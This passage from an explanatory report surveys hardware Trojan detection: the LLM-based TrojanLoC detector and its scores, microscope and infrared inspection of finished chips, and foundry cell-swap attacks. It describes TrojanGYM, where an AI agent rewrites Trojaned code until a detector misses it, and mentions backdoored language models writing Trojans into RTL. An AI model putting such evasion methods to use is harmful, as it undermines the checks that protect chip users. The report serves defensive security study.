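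Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanLoC*, trained a detector on a much larger collection. They had GPT-4.1 write four Trojaned versions of each of about 4,000 clean designs: one that changes the design's function, one that leaks information, one that denies service and one that reduces performance. A language model fine-tuned on RTL turns each module into a list of numbers that represents its content. A second program compresses the list to 128 numbers, and a simple classifier uses these to decide whether the module contains a Trojan.

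The researchers score the result with F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged modules that really contain a Trojan) and recall R (the share of Trojaned modules that the detector flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best versions of TrojanLoC reached an F1 score of 0.99. But about 80% of the modules in the collection contain a Trojan, so a program that flagged every module would have a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, and would score 0.89. The score for recognising clean modules is more informative.

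| Method | F1 for Trojaned modules | F1 for clean modules |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging every module | 0.89 | 0 |
| TrojanSAINT, an older detector that reads netlists | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o, simply asked whether the module has a Trojan | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| TrojanLoC, best version | 0.99 | 0.96 |

These figures imply that TrojanLoC wrongly flags about 4% of clean modules. In a chip with 1,000 clean modules and one Trojan, it would raise about 40 false alarms and probably flag the Trojan too. An engineer can read 41 modules, especially as the tool also ranks individual lines. Xiao and colleagues report that the real Trojan lines consistently ranked in the top 3% to 5%.

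The detector would probably do worse on a real attacker's Trojans. GPT-4.1 wrote all the Trojans in the collection, and the detector may have learned patterns specific to that model's code. Xiao and colleagues removed comments and variable names that gave the Trojans away. They don't say whether they kept all versions of each design together when they split the collection into training and test sets. If they didn't, the detector was tested on designs very similar to ones it was trained on. The detector also relies on publicly available Verilog models, any of which could itself have a backdoor.

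Attackers can also use AI against detectors. Knechtel and colleagues describe TrojanGYM, in which an agent inserts a Trojan, software confirms that it works, and a detector scores the result. The agent then rewrites the code until the score drops, and it evaded detection 83% of the time. A related system, NetDeTox, rewrites small parts of a netlist to get past detectors that look for pirated designs rather than Trojans. It succeeded in 90% of its tests, often while making the circuit smaller.

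Both systems attacked graph neural networks, which learn from the connections between signals or gates, so the systems' success rates may not apply to a detector like TrojanLoC that reads the code as text. Both also needed a detector to practise on. A company could keep its detector private, but an attacker might train a copy or use a similar public one. Attacks are also coming to require less skill. Knechtel and colleagues describe a public contest in which people with little hardware experience used AI agents to insert serious Trojans.

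Detectors that rely on a Trojan's structure may be harder to fool. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) describes LoRD, which traces signals through the netlist and looks for patterns left by Trojans inserted in the RTL. It outperformed a detector based on the language model BERT and the top five teams in a contest. A trigger that compares many bits has to combine them into one signal, so an attacker can disguise that structure but can't remove it. However, ordinary circuits such as address decoders have the same structure, so a detector also needs other evidence.

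### Inspecting the finished chip

All of these checks except TPAD's alarms take place before manufacture. To find a change made at the foundry, a team can open a finished chip and compare it with the layout. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* reports that Endres Puschner and colleagues tested this in 2023 on chips from four generations of manufacturing technology (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres).

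Researchers couldn't alter the finished chips, so they altered the layout files and asked colleagues, who didn't know what to look for, to find the differences. The colleagues removed material from the chips with chemicals and machines and photographed the lowest layers with a scanning electron microscope, taking 4,225 pictures of one chip. Software then compared each standard cell with the layout.

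They found 37 of the 40 changes, including every one in the three older generations, and missed three in the 28-nanometre chip. They also got about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. At that rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms, too many to check by hand.

Puschner's team hoped that better pictures would solve the problem at 28 nanometres. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same pictures in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* and found a deeper cause. They identified each type of cell by the positions of its vias, averaging up to 50 examples of each type to remove noise. They then compared cells of equal width but different function, and scored each pair from 0 to 1 by the share of vias that match.

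The average similarity score was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older generations and 0.5 in the newest, so cells look more alike as they shrink. At 28 nanometres, five pairs had identical patterns, and in all four generations most of the closest matches were pairs of cells with opposite outputs. The researchers showed in simulation, without manufacturing the altered chip, that swapping a few such cells would remove a small processor's protection against untrusted programs.

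Their defence is for the design team to tell its software not to use the cells that look alike. An attacker at the foundry could still insert one, but it would no longer resemble the cell that belongs there. In the 28-nanometre design, banning nine types of cell added 0.013% to the area and 0.022% to the power consumption. When the researchers applied their new comparison method to the original 40 changes, it found all of them, though at 65 nanometres it raised more false alarms than the old method. They expect cells to be even harder to tell apart in newer processes, but nobody has yet tested this method on them.

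Inspection under an electron microscope destroys the chip, so a team can check only a sample. If a of the N chips in a batch contain a Trojan and the team opens t chips, its chance of finding at least one is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − t/N)^a

If every chip has the Trojan, the team needs to destroy only one to find it. If only 50 in 100,000 have it, the team would have to destroy nearly 9,000 for a 99% chance of finding it. If five in 10,000 have it, the team would have to destroy about 6,000 for the same chance. An attacker who wants to alter so few chips would normally need a second set of masks, which is expensive and hard to hide. It would be cheaper to alter one copy on a mask that prints four copies of the chip at once. A quarter of all chips would then contain the Trojan, and 16 samples would give the team a 99% chance of finding it.

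Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, describes a way to inspect a chip without damaging it. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a slightly modified digital camera can photograph the circuit through the back of the chip, even when it is already installed in a product. A customer could check every chip this way. The wavelength is too long to show individual cells in a modern process, but the picture can rule out a large block of extra circuitry. Huang suggests also using self-tests to check the smaller details.

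It is uncertain how often a foundry would try such an attack. *Towards Secure Composition* calls such an attack very unlikely, because discovery would ruin the foundry's business. Dorschel and colleagues recommend that companies start with cheaper precautions, such as signing the layout file and recording every change to it, and reserve microscope inspection for designs that need the highest assurance.

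Comparing pictures of a chip with its layout can't reveal a Trojan that was already in the layout. Dorschel and colleagues assume a clean design, and they exclude dishonest employees, corrupted design tools and malicious licensed blocks. If a layout tool has added extra gates, or a backdoored language model has written a Trojan into the RTL, the malicious circuitry will appear in both the pictures and the layout, so the two will match.

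A team could instead rebuild a netlist from images of the chip and compare it with the RTL, which would expose gates that a layout tool had added. To find a Trojan in the RTL itself, the team needs a description of the circuit that doesn't come from that RTL. The team can write one for AES from the published standard, but the only other description of a new AI accelerator may be a written specification, which no equivalence checker can read.
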